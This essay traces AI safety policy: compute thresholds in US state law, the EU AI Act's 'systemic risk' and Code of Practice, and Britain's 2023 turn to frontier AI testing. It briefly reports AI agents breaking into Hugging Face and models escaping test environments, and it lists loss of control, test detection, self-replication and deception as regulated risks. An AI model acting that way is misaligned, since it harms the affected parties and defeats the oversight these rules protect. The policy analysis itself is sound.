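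If a leading developer became efficient enough to train most of its models with fewer than 10^26 operations, those models would not count as frontier models under the three state laws, however capable they were.

The developer might still be covered, because California counts a company as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model, so the act would not require one for models below the threshold. According to the California Department of Technology, the compute count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes as well as the first training run. If a company used 3 × 10^25 operations to improve an existing model trained with 8 × 10^25, the result would be a frontier model. This closes much of the loophole that Anderljung and colleagues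 described.

The June proposal also offers some evidence about Anthropic's motives. A lower threshold could only bring more of its own models under the rules, and the company also asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. A company that promoted safety rules only to burden its competitors would have had little reason to want this. The evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic already published most of the documents that the law would require, and rivals with weaker safety programmes would have had more to change. The power to block releases is harder to explain as an attempt to burden rivals, since it could hurt Anthropic as much as anyone.

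In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". That phrase more likely refers to how serious an incident must be than to how much compute went into the model, so the incident is probably not evidence against the compute threshold. Lowering 10^26 to 10^25 would not have helped if the law required worse harm before a company had to report.

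### Why the number has lasted

Few of the people who proposed or adopted the 10^26 threshold had much confidence in it. The researchers offered it as an example and suggested lowering it over time. Biden's order used it only until officials could write something better. California's legislators adopted it in an act that also required an annual review. Yet by late 2026, three years after it first appeared in a federal document, the figure was law in three states.

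This is poor evidence that legislators believe serious danger starts at 10^26, because people who don't believe that can still have practical reasons to keep a fixed number. Changing it requires someone to propose and defend a replacement. A threshold that covers too few models also draws little opposition, because companies seldom complain about being left out of a law.

The doubts about the number also do not show that the underlying idea has failed, which was that governments should use a measure that is available early and easy to calculate to find the models worth testing. Anthropic's proposal moved the threshold but kept compute as the measure, as would Hooker's suggestion of a moving threshold. Someone who tracked only the figure would record Anthropic's proposal as a rejection of the researchers' work, although it is closer to their advice that the threshold should fall as algorithms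 improve.

California is also considering measures that would rely less on the threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, along with independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. Her role gave the paper's ideas a clear path into them, though several of the new proposals go well beyond the paper, and Newsom linked them to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from testing environments.

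The California Department of Technology will soon provide better evidence of what the number means to officials. By 1 January 2027 it must recommend whether to change the definition "so that it applies to foundation models at the frontier". It must also consider how simple the definition's test is, and follow any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes. If it finds that leading models fall below 10^26 and recommends a lower threshold or a different measure, the original purpose is still guiding the rule. If it makes that finding but keeps 10^26 for simplicity, administrative convenience has probably become the main reason for the number. The department can only advise, so the legislature could keep the figure for its own reasons.

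## The term "systemic risk" from finance to the EU AI Act

Banking regulators worried about systemic risk long before large language models existed. EU legislators used the same term for the dangers of the most advanced AI models, but much of what it now covers came from AI safety research. The concept of "dangerous capability", by contrast, entered the law with its content intact but mostly without its name.

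### Contagion between banks

Suppose bank A collapses owing €10 million to bank B, which gets none of it back. B has €8 million of capital, the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses, so B fails as well. B owed €6 million to bank C, which has €5 million of capital, so C fails too, even though it never lent anything to A. With €11 million of capital, B would have survived and C would have lost nothing.

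Bank A's collapse is dangerous because the banks are linked by a chain of debts and have little capital to absorb losses. An inspector who examined each bank separately could miss the danger, because it lies mostly in the connections between them.

According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025), systemic risk became a prominent concept after the Great Depression, in which local bank failures had set off cascades across the financial system. Economists formalized the concept in the 1980s and 1990s. Kaufman and Scott's definition, one of the most cited, is the risk of breakdowns "in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU put its own version into a 2010 regulation, which refers to disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market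 and the real economy.

### Platforms with 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 brought the term "systemic risk" into digital law without defining it. According to CMPF, a research centre on media freedom, the DSA's rules on systemic risk apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about one person in ten. Their owners must assess four kinds of risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health, well-being and minors, including gender-based violence. They must then reduce the risks they find and submit to yearly independent audits.

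The DSA kept finance's idea of harm that spreads widely but dropped the chain of failing institutions. A platform that recommends a false claim about a vaccine to millions of people can pose a systemic risk under the DSA even if it is working exactly as its engineers intended and its rivals are unaffected.

The European Commission published a study that suggested how to measure systemic risk, using Russian disinformation as its example. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), the study combined the danger of the content with the size of its audience, so more dangerous content needed a smaller audience to pose a systemic risk.

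### The AI Act's definition in parts

The AI Act does define the term. The definition has three parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them.

| Part | Wording | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" | The risk comes from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models |
| Impact | "a significant impact on the Union market" | The EU's single market is affected, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
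| Spread | "can be propagated at scale across the value chain" | The harm can pass from a model into the products that other companies build on it |

Regulators also need to know which models to look at. The Act presumes that a model is highly capable if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a threshold negotiators set to include the leading models of 2023. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a model above the threshold is highly capable. Its developer must notify the Commission, and can argue that the model does not present systemic risks. Below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case, but it can still designate a model after considering such things as its training data, its autonomy and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

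The Act therefore treats compute as evidence of capability, and capability as evidence of risk. Hacker and colleagues dispute the second step, arguing that high capability can't be enough because a very advanced model might have such good safeguards that it posed no systemic risk. The right to contest a designation supports their argument. But *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, says that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities", which favours the reading that high capability is enough. That reading is also closer to the view of Shevlane and colleagues, who would judge a model's danger by its capabilities.

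### What the term lost and gained

Suppose several hundred European lenders use the same outdated language model to assess loan applications, and a faulty update makes it reject sound businesses across the continent. A bank regulator would recognise this as a systemic risk, since a shared weakness made many institutions fail in the same way at once. It would probably not meet the AI Act's definition, because an outdated model lacks high-impact capabilities. Suppose instead that one of the most advanced models helps a single person make a dangerous virus. This is among the clearest examples of systemic risk in European AI policy, even though the disaster would not need a network of connected institutions.

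Hacker and colleagues consider this a conceptual error. Research on systemic risk in finance has focused for decades on how the parts of a system interact, whereas the AI Act's definition starts from the abilities of individual models. They think the older DSA handles the concept better. A platform stays covered as long as it has enough users, but a model can drop out of the "most advanced" class when its rivals improve.

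Much depends on the word "specific", which they show can be read in three ways:

- **The kind of risk is new.** Only dangers that no weaker model poses would count. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **The level of risk is higher.** A familiar danger would count if the most advanced models made it significantly worse.
- **The ability is merely present.** Any harm from something advanced models can do, such as writing text, would count, even if weaker models can do it too.

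Hacker and colleagues would prefer more open wording but conclude that the second reading is correct under the present law. That reading has odd results. If an older model would help an attacker succeed once in 1,000 attempts and a new model once in 50, the increase makes the risk specific to the new model. A harm that both models cause once in every ten uses would not count as specific to the new model, although it is far more common.

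False statements by chatbots illustrate the problem. A study that Hacker and colleagues cite found a hallucination rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. If better models make fewer errors, it is hard to call the errors a risk specific to the best models. Hacker and colleagues point out that an advanced model's errors may be more convincing and so do more harm, but they see this as only a limited way for errors to meet the definition. Kutterer raised the same difficulty in January 2024. Most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models, and Kutterer saw no reason to exclude a known risk that might become systemic later.

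Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, focuses more on how the term's meaning expanded. In finance, systemic risk arises from the ties between institutions within the system. The AI Act also includes risks from a model's interaction with society, such as the erosion of democracy or the reinforcement of inequality. Financial crises are well documented, while many of these dangers are speculative. Carey concludes that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about what the models might do, and that it is not a measurable category.

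Carey says the term became wider, while Hacker and colleagues say it became too narrow. They are mostly describing different parts of the definition, which covers a wide range of harms but only a narrow set of models. Both agree that a model below the compute threshold could pose a systemic risk if people built it into critical infrastructure.

Carey and Kutterer disagree more directly about whether the new category fits the rest of the Act, in which duties depend on how risky a use of AI is. Kutterer thinks it does, because a systemic risk by its nature isn't confined to one use. Carey objects that a model either has systemic risk or doesn't, which abandons the principle that duties should be proportionate to danger. That objection is too strong for the final rules. A model is still either in the category or outside it, but the Code of Practice that tells companies how to comply says their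 assessments should be more detailed when the risk is greater.

The constitutional objection is that the Act leaves others to make choices that elected legislators should have made. Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, points out that the DSA and the AI Act require companies, under the Commission's supervision, to protect values such as public health and "society as a whole" without defining them. A company may also have to decide when protecting one of these values justifies interfering with someone's rights. The EU's highest court has held that legislators cannot delegate political choices of this kind.

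Palumbo's objection makes it harder to adopt the reforms that Hacker and colleagues want, which would have companies assess discrimination, misinformation and climate damage as systemic risks. Each would require more of the contested judgments that worry Palumbo, unless legislators wrote detailed rules for it. Vague wording can also help companies. In a paper introduced by Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Theodoros Karathanasis asks whether developers will exploit ambiguous terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact".

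### What the Code of Practice put in the category

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission describes the Code's three chapters as separately authored. Only the safety chapter is devoted to systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, though not conclusive proof.

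The chapter's English text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks** come from enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to develop.
- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence** means enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
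- **Harmful manipulation** is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers.

A company that signs must assess all four for every model in the class. It must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types that include risks to fundamental rights, but these count only if the company concludes they are systemic. A developer could therefore consider large-scale discrimination, decide that it doesn't meet the definition and go no further, which it could not do with biological weapons. Hacker and colleagues call this the Code's fundamental-rights gap. They describe the list as a compromise, after considerable tension over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal attention to harms more likely to affect people now.

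Three of the Code's four risks were already in the Act's own explanation of the term, the European Commission's *Recital 110*. The recital contains two lists. The first covers major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and illegal, false or discriminatory content. The second, which the recital credits to "international approaches", includes weapons, cyberattacks, problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", and models that copy themselves or train other models, as well as discrimination and disinformation.

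| Concern | DSA, 2022 | Recital 110, 2024 | Code of Practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Not named | Named | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | Not named | Named | Always assessed |
| Cyberattack | Not named | Named | Always assessed |
| Manipulation or disinformation | Harm to elections and civic discourse | Disinformation | Always assessed, as manipulation |
| Discrimination | Named | Named | Considered, but not on the list of four |
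| Illegal content | Named | Named | Considered, but not on the list of four |

The AI Act introduced the top three concerns, and the Code made them compulsory. The bottom two were in the DSA and the recital but are not among the four on the Code's list.

Recital 110 doesn't name the international approaches it refers to. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers is an obvious candidate, because Kutterer gives it as an example of the approaches that the Act's codes of practice should take into account. A missing comma could help identify the source. The recital refers to weapons "development, design acquisition, or use", without a comma after "design". If an earlier text has the same error, the EU's drafters almost certainly copied from it or from a common source.

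### AI safety research and EU legal habit

The Code matches AI safety research most closely outside the list of four, in an appendix that lists 14 capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk. Eight of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in May 2023 have a clear counterpart there. The ninth, political strategy, is at most part of an item on "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". Two of the eight, long-horizon planning and a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, were missing from every official list discussed earlier.

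The appendix also lists propensities (what a model tends to do) separately from capabilities (what it can do), as the researchers did. A drafter thinking only about terrorists and hackers would have had little reason to make that distinction or to include a model's awareness of being tested. The match is strong evidence that the drafters drew on this research or on later work based on it.

The Code's procedure has a similar source. A company must define tiers of risk, say which safeguards each tier requires and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. This is essentially a scaling policy, a practice Anthropic and METR described in 2023. Companies may also publish less about a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", such as one whose risks they have already assessed and found acceptable. This resembles a suggestion by Anderljung and colleagues that rules should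 apply only to models likely to be more capable than those that tests had shown to be safe.

Most of the structure around this content came from existing EU legal practice. Kutterer observes that the AI Act follows the DSA in giving every provider some duties and the most important providers more. The right to contest a designation resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant technology companies. The Commission had also already used codes of practice for disinformation and hate speech. The main element from outside that practice was the compute threshold, which Kutterer traces to research on AI governance.

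The origin of the requirement of an effect on the "Union market" is harder to trace. Hacker and colleagues suggest that it may come from the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market, but note that the DSA has the same legal basis and no such requirement. The EU's 2010 definition of systemic risk in finance does mention the internal market, so this clause may be a small remnant of banking law, though the only evidence for this is a loose similarity.

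### Who drafted the list

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has nine named authors, whom the Commission appointed as independent experts to lead the drafting. Two of them appear earlier in this history. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the May 2023 paper on dangerous capabilities, and Markus Anderljung was a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Both had published their views before their appointment, as the test for carriers requires. One of the group's three chairs, Marietje Schaake, came from outside AI safety research and was a former member of the European Parliament.

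The authors explained their approach in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, because the core of the legal definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They worried that the 10^25 threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to make clear that the duties concern only risks at the frontier. They relied on the condition that Hacker and colleagues want to abolish. Both groups accept that the present law contains this condition, but they disagree about what the law should be.

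This is good evidence that people who held the safety researchers' ideas wrote them into the Code. It is weaker evidence that they persuaded the EU to care about these risks, because Recital 110 already named weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the Commission may have chosen experts who could write about them. The Code's drafters had more influence over which risks took priority. The recital mentions discrimination alongside the other dangers, but someone decided during the drafting that companies would not always have to assess it.

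Pressure from companies could have produced the same result. The drafters received several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and independent experts. According to Hacker and colleagues, broader duties on fundamental rights would have made costs harder for developers to predict. Companies therefore had a commercial reason to want a short list of risks, while safety researchers could want the same list because they thought those risks were the most severe.

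The obscure and burdensome clauses are better evidence of what the drafters believed. A company gains little from having to forecast when its models will become more dangerous, or from a list of danger signs that includes resistance to having its goals changed. These clauses make most sense if the drafters took loss of control seriously. They don't show what the legislators believed when they passed the Act. Kutterer, a close observer, thinks a pressing deadline, the debate about existential risk, and the similarity to the DSA's systemic risks probably influenced the legislators. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much each factor mattered.

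### Searching for the word and for the content

The term "systemic risk" appears in the EU's financial regulation of 2010, then in the DSA and then in the AI Act. This sequence could suggest that the EU extended an idea from bank supervision to platforms and later to AI, and it explains the label and some of the legal structure. But tracing the term does not lead back to anyone who had written about models that copy themselves or detect when they are being tested.

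A search for those ideas leads to AI safety research within a few steps. The search terms have to be distinctive, such as "alignment with human intent" or "long-horizon planning" rather than "biological weapons".

The strike-out test from the discussion of frames leads to the same conclusion. If "severe risk" replaced "systemic risk" throughout the safety chapter, companies would have almost the same obligations. The financial idea remains mainly in one of six "contributing characteristics", which is that a risk can trigger other risks or chain reactions. Without the four specified risks and the list of capabilities, by contrast, the chapter would describe a procedure with very little to apply it to. By July 2025, the term had lost its link with banks even in the legal press. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explained systemic risks by referring to fundamental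 rights, safety, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

Harmful manipulation is the only item on the list for which a search by content finds two precursors. Persuasion was among the dangerous capabilities listed in May 2023, but the DSA already required platforms to consider harm to elections and public debate, and Hacker and colleagues note that the DSA and the AI Act overlap here. The Code's definition has elements of both, since it refers to a model's persuasive abilities as well as to democratic processes and fundamental rights. The comments and successive drafts from the nine months of work on the Code would be the best place to find out who asked for the item to be included.

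## Ideas and advocacy in Britain's change of AI policy in 2023

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, each in its own sector. By early November the government had hosted an international summit on the dangers of the most capable models and was turning a £100 million taskforce into an institute that would test them. Critics attributed the change to a fringe philosophy or a few technology companies, while officials said they had found a gap and filled it.

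### What changed and when

Ministers said in the white paper that they would regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and that specific regulatory action on foundation models would be "premature". *From Turing to Tomorrow* quotes both statements and gives the fullest chronology of what followed. One of its three authors, Markus Anderljung, was also a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, so he is describing events he had tried to influence.

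| Date in 2023 | Event | The government's position |
|---|---|---|
| March | White paper | Too early for rules on foundation models |
| April | Sunak announces the taskforce | It will build up Britain's capability in foundation models |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | A joint statement mentions "existential threats" and defends the white paper |
| 30 May | The three company heads back a public statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war | No government statement |
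| Early June | Sunak announces the summit | Britain will lead international work on AI safety |
| 12 June | Sunak speaks at a London technology conference | The taskforce will do safety research, with early access to the companies' models |
| June | Ian Hogarth becomes the taskforce's chair | The same |
| 7 September | The taskforce adds "Frontier" to its name | The most capable models pose distinct risks |
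| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute | The state will test models, but won't "rush to regulate" |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park | Governments should work together on frontier risks |
| 8 November | Officials give evidence to MPs | No AI bill for now |

The old policy remained in place. Emran Mian, the civil servant in charge of digital technologies, told MPs on 8 November that the government was "definitely continuing" with the white paper's approach on everything except safety, according to the transcript in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but ministers left it out of that month's King's Speech. Mian said ministers had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. An explanation of the policy change therefore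 has to account for why the government added state testing of frontier models and a summit on the same subject, and why it did so without a new law.

The taskforce's original purpose was the first of the alternatives to lose priority. In April its job was to accelerate Britain's capability in foundation models, according to the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. The day after Sunak's speech of 12 June, the New Statesman noted that he was now describing the same £100 million as money for safety research. Safety had overtaken the original purpose within about seven weeks, though some of that purpose remained, since the company heads had agreed in May to help the taskforce improve public services.

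Britain could also have held a summit on a broader subject. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed one in London on the ethical use of AI. That no longer seems to have been an option by early June, although officials later gave social harms a session at Bletchley. A law on frontier developers remained possible for longer. In June, Sunak spoke of making Britain the home of "global AI safety regulation", but by 26 October he was arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, according to a copy of *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak’s speech on AI*.

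The main change in policy therefore came between late April and 12 June, too early for several popular explanations to account for it. *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July, and most of the researchers who joined or advised the taskforce arrived after that, so the paper and these researchers can explain only what the government did later.

The same applies to *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a joint briefing for policymakers published in August by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre. Two of its five authors, Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, had co-written the May paper on dangerous capabilities, so the briefing shows that the researchers' ideas could reach officials before the summit. But Janjeva and colleagues were responding to a change that had already happened.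 They noted that the white paper gave priority to investment while the prime minister and other senior figures were "now routinely mentioning AI safety", and they wanted to help the government reconcile the two.

### Did Sunak believe it?

Sunak had authority over the decision, so his beliefs matter most, but the idea had reached government before he became prime minister. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that the National AI Strategy of 2021 was mainly about bias, transparency and jobs, but that a section at the end proposed future work on catastrophic risks. Officials therefore did not invent the concern to suit a summit, and the belief explanation passes the hoop test of having an earlier source. However, little came of the proposal for almost two years, so including the idea in a policy document was clearly not enough to change policy.

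The best evidence about Sunak himself comes from his meeting on 24 May with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the meeting, citing two people with knowledge of it. Sunak, his officials and the visitors first talked politely about opportunities for the British economy. Then Sunak surprised them by saying he wanted to discuss the risks, and asked the three executives why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war.

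If this is accurate, Sunak had already come across the idea and was worried enough to raise it with people who seemed ready to talk about growth. But the declaration matches the statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, released on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, since the signatories must have agreed to it before its release. Or the two sources, speaking more than a year later, may have merged two conversations. The official record, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), confirms that the meeting covered risks from disinformation to "existential threats", but does not identify who raised them.

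*From Turing to Tomorrow*, relying on a 2024 news report, says that the company heads discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead a summit. In TIME's version, he invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning. Both could have happened in one meeting, but the company heads' influence depends on who brought the plan. If Sunak did, they at most strengthened a belief he already held. If they did, he got the idea through them, and they may also have put pressure on him.

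Rishi Sunak's speeches add little evidence about whether ideas or their advocates changed the policy, because any prime minister about to host a safety summit would have said similar things. On 12 June he told his audience that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about the most extreme risks. In October, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, he listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the possible extinction of humanity by a superintelligence, but advised against alarm.

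Some of the government's actions are harder to explain as show. In the weeks after the June speech, officials asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the most valuable thing these companies own. The government didn't need the weights to hold a summit. Sunak also pressed other countries to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*), and the final declaration includes the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm". If he had cared only about getting signatures, he would have had good reason to propose milder wording. Mian told MPs that the government would keep funding the institute at the same level until the end of the decade, although ministers risk very little by making promises about later budgets.

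The officials' reasoning also fits the belief explanation. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told MPs that the prime minister had concluded that summer that companies would soon spend 10 to 100 times as much on a model as the $60 million GPT-4 had reportedly cost. More spending would bring more capability, but not even the developers could predict what a new model would be able to do, and by default almost anyone would be able to use it. *Frontier AI Regulation* makes a very similar argument. Mian applied the same reasoning to the division of work within government. He said sector regulators could deal with AI once businesses were using it, but somebody had to examine the most capable models before their release.

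Clifford and Mian were defending a policy they had just carried out, so their evidence is weaker than a private minute from May would be. Still, they were answering detailed questions from sceptical MPs, and they used the idea to explain why the government was doing some things and not others.

The lack of an AI law does not show that Sunak doubted frontier risk. His belief in that risk conflicted with his long-held view that light regulation was a route to growth, and accepting the risk would not have made him give that view up. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, thought the lack of a law should embarrass Sunak, and called him an "inaction man" for warning of dangers to "our way of life" while refusing to rush to regulate. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, thinks Sunak's view softened considerably after he left office, because he told her that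 the right thing was "not to regulate", but he had said something close to that in 2023. He also told her that the companies were working well with the London researchers who test their models, so he was still defending the policy he had chosen.

### Pressure from companies and researchers

Company heads had unusual access to Sunak that spring. Two days after the Downing Street meeting, he met the head of Google's parent company and they discussed opportunities for growth, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). Access alone doesn't show whether the companies pressured the government or persuaded it, so better evidence is what happened when the two sides wanted different things.

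Officials asked the companies for their model weights. The companies considered this unacceptable, since giving the weights to any country would set a precedent for others, including undemocratic ones. TIME reports that officials soon found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request, privately conceded that it had been a mistake, and concluded that it was better to keep the companies friendly. The two sides then had to settle whether the companies could watch the tests. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs, and the testers agreed not to put classified information into the models.

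Company pressure helps to explain the terms officials settled for, though it cannot explain why they asked for the weights. The testing agreement that nine companies accepted at Bletchley was also voluntary, and Clifford acknowledged to MPs that a company could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by the campaigning journalists of The Citizens, suggests that large technology companies had much to gain from "doomist" talk, because it could distract from their present conduct and keep out competitors. The common theory that they wanted to keep out competitors fits the evidence badly, because that would have required rules that smaller firms found hard to meet, and Britain imposed no rules on anyone. The suggestion about distraction is harder to dismiss, since voluntary tests for future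 dangers are probably cheaper for a company than strict enforcement against present harms.

Safety researchers and their allies got much less than they asked for. Janjeva and colleagues wanted the government to explore licensing, registration and liability for developers. The open letter of March 2023 had called for new regulators and certification as well as a pause. Ministers adopted the proposals that the companies could accept and that were compatible with Sunak's dislike of regulation. This suggests the researchers had little power to compel the government, though they may well have persuaded it.

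The advocates had more leverage over the taskforce's work than over the decision to create it. Mian told MPs that for some technical expertise the government had relied on "quite a small set of organisations", some of them very small. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement of 30 May, among the first partners. Officials who needed these groups' help could hardly ignore their views on what was worth testing.

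### Carriers and advisers

| Person | What we know of their earlier views | Role, and when it began |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Technology investor who knew the heads of the leading AI companies | Helped to design the taskforce in spring 2023; later represented Sunak for the summit |
| Ian Hogarth | Signed the March letter; called for slowing "the race to God-like AI" | Chair of the taskforce, June |
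| Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano | Co-wrote the May paper on dangerous capabilities | Advisory board by September; reviewed the discussion paper in October |
| David Krueger | AI safety researcher | Taskforce research team by September |
| Sara Hooker and Arvind Narayanan | Hooker later became a leading critic of compute thresholds; Narayanan was known for challenging exaggerated claims about AI | Reviewed the discussion paper in October |

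Hogarth is the clearest example of a person who carried safety ideas into government. In a magazine article quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, he predicted that it would probably take "a catastrophe" to wake governments up. He published it before his appointment, when he had no official policy to defend. But his appointment came after Sunak had announced the summit, so it was more likely a result of the policy change than its cause. If Sunak had still wanted the taskforce to build British models, he would have had little reason to choose Hogarth.

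Clifford is the only person in the table who had a government role on the taskforce before the policy change. A profile in TIME describes the taskforce he helped design in the spring as a body to lead AI safety research. The April press release gave it a different main job, so the profile may be attributing a later purpose to the original taskforce. Clifford could also have argued for safety from the start and failed, or only partly succeeded. Of all the carriers, he had the best opportunity to influence the decision in May, but his earlier views on frontier risk are among the least documented.

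The people who brought these ideas into government made a visible difference once they were in post. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, by the end of October Hogarth had tripled its research team and had 11 partner organisations working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and "deceptive behaviour". AI safety researchers were concerned about deception by models long before ministers were. Hogarth had the authority to make these decisions, and they matched beliefs he had already published, so they count as the idea's influence, whatever led Sunak to appoint him.

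However, the advisers did not all come from one camp. Of the seven people on the taskforce's first advisory board, only Bengio and Christiano were prominent AI researchers. Another was the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The eight reviewers of the UK government's discussion paper on frontier AI included Hooker and Narayanan as well as Bengio and Christiano, and the paper concedes that some experts consider some of the risks overstated. Officials had therefore heard from sceptics before the summit. But the reviewers "only provided comments", so sceptics could correct the case for worrying about frontier AI but had no say in the summit's subject, which the government had already chosen.

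### The dispute over effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Some of its donors have paid for a large share of AI safety research, and several critics have argued that this money bought the movement control of British policy. Spiked magazine's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) made the claim most bluntly, saying that billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried had made fringe beliefs respectable and that "the weirdos have captured Westminster".

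Byline Times reported that Christiano had publicly supported effective altruism and had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with the movement. It also reported that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to the movement. The department responsible for the taskforce did not answer the journalists' questions about how it would handle conflicts of interest.

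These facts show that people with ties to the movement advised the government, but not that the ties caused the policy. Everyone whom Byline Times connects with effective altruism took up their role after the policy changed in June. Grants are also ambiguous evidence, because funders look for researchers who already share their concerns. For two of the four people it examines, the investigation's complaints concern ties to companies. Clifford's firm had taken investment from two founders of DeepMind, and Google had given several million dollars to Bengio's research institute. If company money explains their advice, effective altruism doesn't, unless both influences favoured the same advice.

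A small piece of evidence from inside the movement supports the same conclusion. Pieters (2023), who posted *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce* on the movement's main online forum, did not see the April announcement as a victory and thought its primary motive appeared to be economic growth. One post doesn't show what the whole movement thought, and people with private access to officials would not have written about that access there.

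Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give a more careful account of how such a movement could have influence. They studied four of its activities: forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and community building through web forums and career advice. They found that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into an "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so they would continue to influence how the world discusses AI.

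This describes a route by which ideas could spread well before 2023, and it helps explain why the government found so many people with similar views when it looked for experts. But Ahmed and colleagues studied the community, not any one government's decision, so their findings would be the same whether or not Sunak had met any of its members.

Clifford and Mian replied to the related charge that the summit ignored present harms in favour of speculative ones. Mian called the supposed split between the two groups of critics "massively oversold". Clifford pointed to a demonstration at Bletchley in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, objected that American agencies were getting detailed instructions on the use of AI in policing, immigration and housing, while Britain's voluntary standard for disclosing the government's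 own algorithms had produced six reports in more than a year. The exchange supports the critics on priorities, because officials were willing to call bias a safety issue but most of the new effort went into frontier risk. It is no evidence that effective altruists were responsible.

### Safety as a hook for national standing

Sunak had other reasons to want something like this. He needed sources of growth, his government had promised to make Britain an "AI superpower", and leaving the EU had given ministers a reason to look for fields Britain could lead. The joint statement of 24 May describes Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion". The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) called the summit something of a coup for Sunak, since few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have expected other countries to let Britain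 take the lead. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* said his effort suggested a prime minister thinking of his legacy, and perhaps of a later career in Silicon Valley. The institute also thought that few voters would notice the summit, which makes electoral advantage an unlikely motive.

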